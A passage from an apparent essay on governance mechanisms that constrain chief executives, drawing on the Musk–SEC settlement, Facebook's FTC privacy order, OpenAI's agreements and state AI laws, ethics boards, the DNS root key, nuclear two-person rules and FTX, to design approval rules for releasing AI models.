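None of this directly measures how much an approver's dependence on the chief executive matters. In an experiment completed in 2022, 85 senior finance staff at public companies imagined a controller, the executive who runs the accounting department, whose finance chief wants a misleading profit figure. Neither the finance chief's power nor the way the company paid the controller significantly affected their answers. Participants who saw more of the chief executive's influence behind the instruction thought controllers were less likely to comply.

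This is a reason to be cautious about the importance of dependence, but not strong evidence against it. The participants were so anxious to give respectable answers that the analysis relied on what they expected other controllers to do. The result about the chief executive came from an exploratory test, and participants only read about a powerful boss, which is very different from having one.

A 2020 study found that pressure to meet a financial target made finance managers more likely to report warning signs to the chief executive, but less likely to go to the outside auditor if that failed. If a company relies on its safety staff to contact the directors on their own initiative, the directors may therefore hear least from them when the pressure is greatest.

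Directors can also depend on a chief executive in ways that do not involve pay. Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma surveyed members of public companies' audit committees for *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk* (2017). Committees did less to assess fraud risk and management's honesty when the responding member had a social tie to the chief executive. The difference was largest for checks the chief executive could see, which suggests that members were protecting the relationship. The survey cannot rule out other explanations, such as members knowing from experience that a friend was honest. But a friend of the chief executive can still count as an independent director under the usual rules, so a company choosing directors to approve its releases should ask about friendships as well as money.

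## Approval rules imposed on founders and companies from outside

A founder with enough votes can repeal almost any rule the company makes for itself. A rule that a regulator obtains in a settlement is harder to escape, because only the regulator or a court can lift it. In a 2018 settlement with American regulators, Elon Musk agreed to get a lawyer's approval before publishing certain statements about Tesla. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to privacy controls that protected some of its overseers from dismissal by Mark Zuckerberg. But Musk repeatedly posted without asking the lawyer, and Facebook's overseers could not stop a product.

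Rules imposed from outside may let outsiders block an act beforehand or only learn of it, often afterwards. Most of those that now apply to AI companies let outsiders learn of a release but not block it.

### Musk and the securities lawyer

On 7 August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured." He had no firm funding. The SEC charged him with fraud in September, and he settled two days later. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he gave up the chairmanship of Tesla's board for at least three years. Tesla also had to add two independent directors and create a permanent board committee, according to NYU Law's entry on the case.

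The settlement also contained an approval rule. According to the SEC's filing in *SEC v Musk*, a court judgment of 16 October 2018 ordered Musk to follow Tesla's procedures for pre-approving his written statements, including social media posts. The rule applied to statements that "contain, or reasonably could contain, information material to the Company or its shareholders," as quoted by Jim Hamilton Blog (2019), which covers securities law. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

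The approver was an experienced securities lawyer whom Tesla employed or designated. The SEC had to find the lawyer acceptable, as the law firm Weil noted, but the lawyer still worked for a company that Musk ran.

On 19 February 2019, Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, well above the company's delivery forecast. The lawyer saw the post only after Musk published it and helped him write a correction that evening. The SEC asked the court to hold Musk in contempt and told the judge it was "stunning" that he had not sought approval for any of his posts about Tesla (Hull, 2019, *Elon Musk Hasn’t Had a Single Tesla Tweet Pre-Approved by a Lawyer*).

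Musk's lawyers replied that the procedures let him use his own reasonable judgment about which posts were material. If so, the rule hardly restrained him, because he could bypass the approver by deciding that a post was not material. The GPT-4 test in India was similar, because the people who wanted to run the trial apparently also decided whether it needed approval.

The judge, Alison Nathan, told the two sides to negotiate. On 26 April 2019 they agreed on a list of topics that needed approval, which avoided a ruling on contempt (Hull 2019, *Tesla CEO and the SEC Settle Legal Battle*). Musk paid no further fine. The list included Tesla's finances, unpublished production figures, possible mergers and Musk's own dealings in Tesla shares.

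A list is a better design than a general test, because anyone can see whether a post is about production figures. But Musk and the SEC soon disagreed about the list as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2021 that the SEC had written to Tesla about two more posts. In the first, from July 2019, Musk said how many solar roofs he hoped Tesla would make each week. In the second, from May 2020, he said Tesla's share price was too high, and the shares fell about 10% that day. Tesla answered that the first post was only an aspiration and the second a personal opinion, so neither needed approval. The SEC accused Tesla of neglecting its duties under the court's order but did not go back to court over either post.

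In November 2021 Musk asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded documents from the company. Musk then asked a court to end his 2018 settlement with the SEC, arguing that the agency was using it to harass him and restrict his speech. Judge Lewis Liman refused in April 2022, an appeals court agreed in May 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024. The SEC's settlement with Musk's trust in May 2026 concerned a separate case about his purchase of Twitter shares (SEC, 2026). Nothing made public since 2024 seems to have ended the 2018 settlement.

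Musk failed to get rid of the rule, but no court has punished him for breaking it. The SEC had little to gain from a long fight over whether one post about solar roofs was an aspiration or a forecast. The $20 million fine was also only about a thousandth of Musk's wealth at the time, and he later wrote on Twitter that the original post had been "Worth it."

Other parts of the settlement worked better. Musk gave up the chairmanship, and Tesla appointed two new directors. Anyone could check those changes, and they did not depend on Musk's continued cooperation. The new directors were not necessarily tough on him, though. One of them, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, had publicly called himself a close friend of Musk's.

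### Facebook's privacy committee

Zuckerberg held nearly 60% of Facebook's votes and could choose its directors, so he was harder to bind than Musk, who owned only about a fifth of Tesla. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order, which took effect in 2020.

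The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) created several protected positions:

- An *independent privacy committee* of outside directors meets at least four times a year. Managers brief it on privacy risks, and it also meets the outside assessor without managers present.
- An *independent nominating committee*, also made up of outside directors, must recommend anyone who joins or leaves the privacy committee. The board cannot make these changes without its recommendation.
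- *Compliance officers* run the privacy program. The privacy committee approves their appointment, and Facebook can remove them only if a majority of that committee agrees.
- An *outside assessor* checks the program every two years. Facebook selects the assessor, but both the privacy committee and an FTC official must approve the choice.

The order also limits Zuckerberg's power to remove privacy committee members. Facebook had to amend its charter to require two-thirds of the votes to remove a member for doing the committee's work in good faith. Zuckerberg, with 60%, would need support from the holders of at least another 6.7%, or one-sixth of the votes he did not control. A majority could still remove a member for an unrelated reason, unless that reason was a pretext.

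Facebook's compliance officers have better protection than OpenAI's safety advisers, whose terms the chief executive can decline to renew. The FTC emphasized in its announcement that neither Zuckerberg nor Facebook's employees could remove the officers. However, the order does not protect their pay, so a chief executive could still penalize an officer who resists him by cutting it.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers also have to certify each quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and each year that the company complies with the whole order. A false certification can bring personal civil and criminal penalties. Facebook wrote in *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019) that "the process stops at the desk of our CEO." But he has to consider only his personal knowledge, statements from staff who run the program, and summaries of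 the company's privacy reviews and incident reports. He can therefore honestly certify a bad program if the staff send him reassuring summaries.

The order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks before launching or changing a product, and to record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the risk is serious, Facebook must also record any known safeguards it decided against, and why. The assessor receives a list of these decisions every quarter. This process documents decisions well, and an AI company could easily copy it. But the reviewers work for Facebook, and the order does not prevent senior managers from overruling them.

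### The dissenting commissioners

Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement. Chopra (2019) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the privacy committee could not veto management decisions. Facebook could decide how much data to collect as long as it documented its reasons. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of requiring them to install seatbelts.

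He also doubted the committee's independence, because the nominating committee chooses its members and Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the nominating committee. The two-thirds rule covers only removal, so a founder who dislikes a director can still vote against them at the next election.

Chopra considered the personal certifications worthwhile but weak, partly because, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, they are not based on a measurable standard. He also objected that the settlement released Zuckerberg and other executives from liability for past breaches of the 2012 order, even though the commissioners who supported the settlement cited no sworn testimony from any of these executives. After such a release, a founder might expect the company to pay for the next breach too.

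MIT Technology Review reported that Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court, and that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

The majority had a reasonable case for settling, because a trial could have taken years and a judge might not have ordered a privacy committee or protected compliance officers. But the settlement mainly ensured that certain people would find out what Facebook had done, and Chopra was right that it did not create an approval rule.

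### What the assessor found

In May 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program at Facebook, by then called Meta. It also alleged that the company had let some app developers keep receiving users' data until mid-2020, after promising to cut them off. Another allegation, about a messaging app for children, concerned events before the new order took effect.

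It is hard to judge how serious the problems were. The allegations are heavily redacted and seem to rest largely on the first report by the assessor, Protiviti, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's commentary, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. EPIC, a privacy group, published a letter from campaigners quoting Protiviti's view that the program needed "substantial additional work." Meta described the developers' access as a coding oversight and said it had disclosed this and the messaging errors itself. Its lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing that the company "does vigorously dispute" the allegations (FTC, 2024).

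Nobody has publicly alleged that Zuckerberg overrode the privacy committee or signed a false certificate. The assessor did better than its predecessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to Chopra, PricewaterhouseCoopers was evaluating Facebook's privacy controls while the company was breaking the 2012 order.

The FTC then proposed requiring Meta to get the assessor's written confirmation that its privacy program fully complied with the order before releasing any new or modified product. This would have given the power to block releases to an assessor whom Zuckerberg could not easily dismiss. The requirement was also extremely broad, since a fault anywhere in the program could delay a harmless change to a button. A rule limited to products with serious privacy risks would be easier to defend, and an AI company could similarly require approval only for its most capable models.

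Meta argued that the FTC had no authority to change the order. A federal appeals court declined to pause the FTC's proceeding in March 2024 (Mehrotra (2024)) but revived Meta's legal challenge in May 2025 (MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025)). In April 2026 the government asked a lower court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceeding (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). The dispute over whether the court or the FTC was in charge continued in November 2026 (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

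More than three years after the FTC proposed the new power, it was not in force. A regulator that wants the power to block products needs to get it in the original order, when the company is keen to settle.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed them not to oppose its restructuring. They used it partly to secure the powers of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, including its power to halt a release.

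The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes a little further by requiring a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the contract requires staff to get the committee's consent before each release, OpenAI has an approval rule that its chief executive, Sam Altman, cannot lift. But the memorandum also describes the right as "consistent with current practice," so it may mean only the power to delay releases that the committee already had. The contract went to the attorney general and does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct.

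Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. This access would not have solved the problem of December 2022, when Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India. Kolter's right to information would be stronger if it covered what the safety staff know as well as what managers tell the directors.

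California can also enforce its agreement. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. OpenAI must give advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it would give the attorney general time to ask a court to intervene. The agreement sets no fine for a breach.

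How far the committee constrains Altman still depends largely on whether it is willing to use its power. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within a week. There is no public case of the committee stopping a release that Altman wanted.

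*Not For Private Gain* was more positive about the terms. It pointed out that the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security issues, which include all of the committee's decisions. The directors therefore could not lawfully oppose a refusal on the grounds of cost.

### When breaking a published process is illegal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most powerful models. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for.

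In California, a company can break the law by breaking its own approval rule, but only if the rule is in its framework. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it does not have to give anyone a veto over the chief executive. A company whose framework requires two signatures breaks the law if its chief executive releases a model with only one. If the framework gives the chief executive the final word, as OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does, releasing a model against the safety advisers' recommendation is not in itself a breach.

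This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise approval rule exposes them to fines that a vague one does not. Companies can also keep their stricter promises in a separate document, as Anthropic did when it published a compliance framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. And a company can change its framework as long as it publishes any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. A founder could therefore legally replace an approval rule before a release, but the company would have to disclose the change.

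The wording of a framework has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. Musk and the SEC had similarly disagreed about what their list of topics covered. An approval rule that named the approvers and applied to every new model would leave less room for such arguments.

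SB 53 also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a chief executive falsely told the public that the safety committee had approved a model, the company could be fined. The law less clearly covers the same false statement made privately to a colleague. It also protects safety staff who report serious dangers and requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

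New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Fines for later violations can reach $3 million, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. Much of its final wording follows California's, so a company that breaks its own framework can probably be punished in New York too. However, Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement mentioned lawsuits only over missing reports and false statements. An earlier version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that provision.

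Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar. Its main addition is a requirement that large developers undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. Audits could matter more than the size of the fines, because an attorney general can't sue over a missing signature until someone notices it. An auditor might notice it, though probably months after the release.

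### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company can learn of a breach much sooner. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

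OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask an organization to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. METR's staff have access because Anthropic agreed to it, and they cannot order the company to do anything. They can tell the public, which might discourage a chief executive from overruling the safety staff, especially if employees know that they can speak to the assessors without being punished. OpenAI's dispute with the safety researcher Tomek Korbak, which was partly over communications with METR, shows why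 companies need to give employees explicit permission to speak to assessors.

Redactions can also weaken what assessors tell the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's November report on the acceleration of research at the company, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true. METR still published its conclusion, but readers had to trust its judgment on evidence they could not see.

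When a company is about to release a model, a delay in publishing an assessor's report could matter more than a redaction. If an assessor discovers on Monday that the chief executive has ignored a refusal, and the model comes out on Thursday, a report published the following month will not stop it. The agreements would be stronger if they let assessors immediately tell the outside directors about any missing or overruled approval. The directors would then have a chance to block the release without making the company's secrets public.

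### Fines and the power to block

The arrangements differ in who can stop an act and what a breach costs:

| Arrangement | Who can block the act beforehand | Who learns of it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's settlement | Tesla's securities lawyer, if Musk asks | Everyone, once Musk posts | A possible contempt ruling; none so far |
| Facebook's order | No outsider | Privacy committee and assessor, mostly each quarter | Court penalties or a stricter order |
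| OpenAI's agreements | Safety and Security Committee | Kolter, if the company's directors know | A lawsuit, with no fixed fine |
| State AI laws | No outsider | State officials, after incidents; Illinois auditors yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |
| Embedded assessors | No outsider | The assessors, within their agreed access | Bad publicity |

The fines under the state laws are tiny for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Meta, which also develops AI models, made about $60 billion in profit in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), which is about $1 million every nine minutes. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that expected to earn tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model a week early, although the lawsuit and the headlines might.

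Facebook's $5 billion penalty was much larger, about 9% of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Chopra argued that even after paying it, the company might have profited from violating the order. He wanted the penalty to exceed the gain, as in 2012, when the FTC fined Google more than five times what it had earned from a violation. A similar approach for an AI company would base the fine on what it earned from the model it released without approval.

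Courts can impose far larger penalties. MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October 2026 over privacy and content moderation. That is about five months of the company's 2025 profit, large enough to matter to a chief executive, but the judge imposed it for conduct that had gone on for years.

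## Systems in which no one person can act alone

Fines punish a chief executive only after he or she has broken a rule. Some organizations instead arrange the work so that no one person, however senior, can complete it alone. American universities and hospitals do this for experiments on people, and the organization that holds the internet's most important signing key does it for the use of that key. US nuclear forces also have two-person rules, but these bind everyone except the president.

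### The veto of a research ethics board

Under a US federal rule on research with human subjects, a committee called an institutional review board must approve a study before it begins. The officials who run the university or hospital may review an approved study again and stop it, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by the board, according to HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The Food and Drug Administration has the same provision for the research it regulates, in eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

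A single added sentence in OpenAI's 2025 framework could take away the chief executive's power to permit what the safety advisers advise against.

The federal rule also blocks some of the easier ways to bypass the board. One experienced member can quickly approve a low-risk study or a minor change, but a study that this member considers more than minimally risky goes to the full board, even if the researcher disagrees. That member can't refuse a study alone, because only the board can do so, at a meeting. Members with a conflicting interest may answer questions but may not take part in the review. The same rule would have excluded Altman from OpenAI's first safety committee whenever it discussed his own proposals. The minutes must record the number of votes for and against, and a researcher whose study is refused must be given written reasons.

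The rule does little to make the approvers independent. It requires only one member from outside the institution, does not protect members from dismissal, and lets an applicant look for a friendlier board. For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators made up a medical device and applied to several boards for permission to test it on people. Two refused on safety grounds. Another approved the test and called the device "probably very safe," without checking the application's false claim that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared it.

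The investigators also advertised a fake ethics board, and a real research company asked it to approve trials involving invasive surgery. These undercover tests are old and too few to show how many boards are careless. But GAO more recently counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and found that one of the agencies that oversee them aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year. An AI company that copies the one-way veto should name the committee in the rule and forbid anyone to take a model it has refused to another committee.

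### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numerical address in the Domain Name System. Digital signatures let the computer detect a forged answer, and the chain of signatures leads to a single key at the root of the system. Anyone who could secretly use this key could make forged answers look genuine. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites. It publishes its rules under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

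PTI's staff are not supposed to activate these devices without outsiders. Each site has seven "crypto officers," who may not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a device, and at least three must stay present while it is active. Another seven outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backup, and five of them are needed to restore the backup from those shares.

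The officers' smartcards all use the PIN 11223344, which is printed in the policy, so the system doesn't rely on a secret password. The cards are kept in safe deposit boxes at PTI's sites, and each officer has a key to one box. PTI also broadcasts the ceremonies live and posts audit footage afterwards.

PTI chooses the outsiders who use the cards. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, it selects these officers from volunteers, may dismiss one who attends no ceremony in a year, and may retire one who has served more than five years. It retires at most one long-serving officer at each regular ceremony, which would slow an operator that wanted to appoint three obedient ones. The limit does not cover every kind of departure, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) lists replacing two officers among the day's objectives. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*,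 all seven seats at the eastern site changed hands between 2022 and 2025. Six of those who left had served since 2010, so this looks like ordinary turnover, but it shows that an operator could replace a full set of approvers in about four years without doing anything unusual.

PTI can also proceed without the officers in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the boxes if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. Staff must film the event and prepare signed statements about it. The officers are therefore better protection against secret use of the key than against an operator willing to force the boxes open on the record. That protection is still valuable, because a chief executive who had to do the equivalent to release a model could not later describe it as a misunderstanding.

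### Nuclear launch authority

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Officers have to follow an order only if it is legal, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's authority largely to policy tradition, first recorded in a 1948 National Security Council document.

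The famous two-person rules apply to people below the chief executive. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes how the two members of a missile crew turn their keys together to send a "launch vote." A launch requires votes from two crews, so one crew cannot start a war by itself.

A single crew cannot prevent a missile launch either. If one launch center tries to block an authorized launch, several others can override it, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the crews on the ground are compromised. The Air Force also screens its staff for reliability, to remove both people who might launch without an order and "those who would be less likely to turn keys when ordered."

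The crews check that the order is genuine, but nobody asks them to judge whether it is wise. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the purpose is to prevent a lone individual from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure." An order from the president is authorized, so the rule does not stop it. A company can easily create the same arrangement by accident. If two engineers have to confirm only that a release order came from the chief executive's office, the company has two-person control but no approval rule.

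The president alone has this power so that the United States can respond quickly to an attack. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, which by some estimates would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. This reason hardly applies if the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, and members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to restrict first use. It applies even less to releasing an AI model, because that decision doesn't have to be made within minutes.

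### The exemption in FTX's code

When software enforces an approval rule, nobody has to be brave enough to refuse a request. The program blocks anyone who lacks the required signatures, unless a programmer has written an exception. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had an exception for its founder's trading firm.

FTX did not normally let traders' balances fall below zero. Gary Wang, the exchange's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified in October 2023 that he and the engineer Nishad Singh had written code that let only Alameda Research do so (Fortune, 2023). Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded both companies, ordered the change in 2019, according to Wang's testimony (Courthouse News). The code eventually gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit, according to another Fortune report (2023). Wang activated the privileges on 31 July 2019, the same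 day Bankman-Fried told the public that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's" (Morris, *Alameda Research used customer funds as early as 2019, Gary Wang testifies*).

Wang had admitted fraud and was cooperating with prosecutors, so he had a reason to emphasize that he was following orders. But the jury that convicted Bankman-Fried also saw the code.

Both Wang and Singh testified that the exemption originally had a legitimate purpose, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. If so, the engineers built it as a convenience for one account, without knowing it would be used for fraud, and it was still in place when the founder wanted billions of dollars. FTX did have a second person to check changes, since Wang's job included reviewing other people's code. But Wang owned about 10% of the company and Bankman-Fried about 90%, and Wang described Bankman-Fried as the ultimate decision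 maker.

A system that blocks unapproved AI models could develop a similar flaw. Engineers would need to keep a list of internal accounts that can test a model before approval, and the chief executive could ask them to add one important customer to it. The approval rule therefore has to cover the list and the system's code as well as the model. Someone who does not work for the chief executive should be told about every change to the list or the code.

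### Who else can use a chief executive's exemption

An exemption for the chief executive also helps criminals who pose as executives to get money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message but found the familiar faces on the call reassuring. Hong Kong police said the faces were AI-generated fakes.

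IC3, the FBI's center for reports of internet crime, put losses from "business email compromise" at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. In these crimes, someone poses as an executive, a supplier or another business contact and persuades staff to send money. The total therefore covers much more than impersonation of chief executives, and it excludes unreported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI*, an article on the bureau's figures, describes criminals using AI to write emails in the style of a particular company's leaders.

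The Arup fraud also shows that apparent agreement among several people on a call is poor evidence of approval, because one criminal can fake all of them. Each approver should read the request in the company's own system and then sign it with a separate physical device. An impostor with a convincing voice would still have to steal several devices or trick their holders into signing.

### How much protection another approver adds

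Suppose a chief executive asks for something the approvers should refuse, and each of them refuses with probability 0.4, a number invented for this example. In the hospital experiments, the proportion of nurses who refused ranged from 1 in 22 to 16 in 18.

Suppose a request needs the consent of all three approvers, and each consents independently with probability 0.6. The request then passes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the rule blocks it 78.4% of the time.

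If a company needs approval from any two of five people, the check on the chief executive is far weaker than with a single approver, even though more people are involved. A request fails only if at least four of the five refuse. If each person refuses independently with probability 0.4, all five refuse with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.010, and exactly four refuse with probability 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or about 0.077. The request therefore has an 8.7% chance of being blocked, compared with 40% with a single approver.

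| Rule | Chance of blocking a bad request |
|---|---|
| One approver | 40% |
| All of three | 78.4% |
| Any two of five | 8.7% |
| Any three of seven, as for the root key | 9.6% |
| Any five of seven, as for its backup | 58.0% |
| All of three, who refuse or yield together | 40% |
| All of three, if the executive can replace each refuser once | 40.7% |
| All of three, if the executive can do so twice | 18.0% |
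| All of three, with unlimited replacement | Tends to zero |

Rules that require only some of the approvers to agree allow for people who are ill, travelling or have lost their cards, and they prevent one stubborn person from blocking everything. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, requiring all three blocks about 14% of them, while requiring any two of five blocks hardly any. But a company that uses such a rule for convenience gives up most of the veto. Requiring all three and naming a deputy for each would cope with absences while giving up less of the veto, as long as a deputy can act only when the approver is away and not when the approver has refused.

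The 78.4% also holds only if the approvers decide independently. If all three read the same misleading test report, or the chief executive persuades them in one meeting, they may all refuse or all yield. The second and third approvers then add nothing, and the figure falls to 40%. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes how robbers exploited this in 1983 at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where the vault needed two guards. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards, who gave in. An insider had told the robbers which guards to pick.

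Approvers can also influence each other for the better. Milgram found that people were more likely to refuse after two colleagues had refused. When all three approvers must agree, one refusal blocks the request, so encouraging others to refuse adds little beyond making the first person harder to single out for punishment. When any two of five can approve, it takes four refusals to block a request, so one person's influence on the others could decide the outcome.

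The power to replace approvers weakens these rules the most. Suppose the executive can dismiss anyone who refuses, and each successor also refuses with probability 0.4. With one replacement for each of the three seats, a seat withholds approval only if two people in a row refuse, which has a probability of 0.16. The rule then blocks the request 1 − 0.84³ = 40.7% of the time. With two replacements per seat the figure is 18.0%, and it approaches zero as the executive tries more people. In practice it would fall faster, because executives don't pick successors at random. An applicant who can go from one ethics board to the next has much the same advantage without dismissing anyone.

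### Four designs and the two OpenAI cases

The two cases contain three failures: Microsoft's bypass in India, the false claim Altman allegedly made to the directors that GPT-4 features had been cleared, and a similar false claim about GPT-4 Turbo that Murati says he made to her. Four designs could have applied to these failures, but none would have dealt with all three.

Each approver signs a decision with their own cryptographic key, and the record identifies the exact model and the date. Directors and senior staff can read the record directly. With such a record, Helen Toner could have seen during the December 2022 meeting that two features had no approval, and Murati could have looked for a signed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo and found none. The record would not have prevented the test in India, because people notice a missing entry only if they know that the model is in use.

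A *release gate* prevents the company's servers from offering a model to outsiders until they have verified the required signatures. With a gate, a false statement that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo would have had no effect on its release, no matter who believed it. Murati testified that she sent the model to the DSB anyway, but with a gate the review would not have depended on her suspicion. A gate on OpenAI's own servers would not have helped in India, because Microsoft already had the model. It also would not have corrected what the directors heard about the features, though it could have kept those features from the public until the DSB approved them.

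Requiring approval from people the executive cannot remove would have stopped none of the three failures. Protection from dismissal matters once an approver says no, but nobody asked the DSB in the India case, and nobody has reported that it refused the features or GPT-4 Turbo. Such protection also has limits in practice. The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal authority to do so, and most of them still lost their seats.

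*Controls on the partner's own servers.* OpenAI could have delivered GPT-4 to Microsoft in encrypted form, with separate permissions for testing by Microsoft's staff and for public use. Microsoft's servers would have received the key for public use only after DSB members signed. Without those signatures, the team running the Indian version of Bing would have found that the new model did not work there and had to ask why.

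Microsoft could probably have defeated such a lock, since it owned the machines and employed the people who ran them. Its engineers might have labeled users in India as internal testers, for instance, but they would have had to do it deliberately. If the cause was a product team that thought of GPT-4 as an upgrade to an existing test, a lock that a determined engineer could break would have been enough. OpenAI would also have needed Microsoft's consent to install the lock, and the best time to ask was before handing over the model, while Microsoft still wanted something from OpenAI.

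| Design | GPT-4 in India | Features described to the directors | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures recorded at the source | Not stopped | False statement exposed at once | False statement exposed at once |
| Release gate at OpenAI | Not stopped | False statement not corrected | False statement made harmless |
| Approvers the executive cannot remove | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
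| Controls on the partner's servers | Stopped, unless someone deliberately broke them | Not stopped | Little effect on what OpenAI's staff heard |

A signed record is probably the cheapest of the four designs and would have exposed both false statements, so a company could sensibly start there. The company should still protect its approvers, even though that design looks useless in the table. As the record and the gate work better, an executive gains less by going around the approvers and is more tempted to replace them.

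### One person to stop, several to start

Waiting for signatures does little harm in most emergencies if any one of several people can stop a model but restarting it takes all the approvers. Existing emergency rules mostly follow this pattern. HHS rules let researchers change an approved study without waiting for the ethics board only when necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. An AI company could similarly let the engineer on duty restrict a model, shut it down or return to the last approved version, but not deploy a new one. If the fix requires a new version, one approver could quickly approve a minor change, as a single ethics board member can, while larger changes wait for the other approvers.

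If a company's approval rule has an exception for emergencies, someone will eventually call a commercial problem an emergency. The Air Force instruction permits a breach of the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security, but states that "War plan exercises are not considered emergencies." A company's rule could likewise exclude a rival's launch, a customer's deadline or the date of a conference. It could also require an immediate report to the outside directors whenever anyone uses the exception, much as PTI has to film the drilling of its safe deposit boxes.

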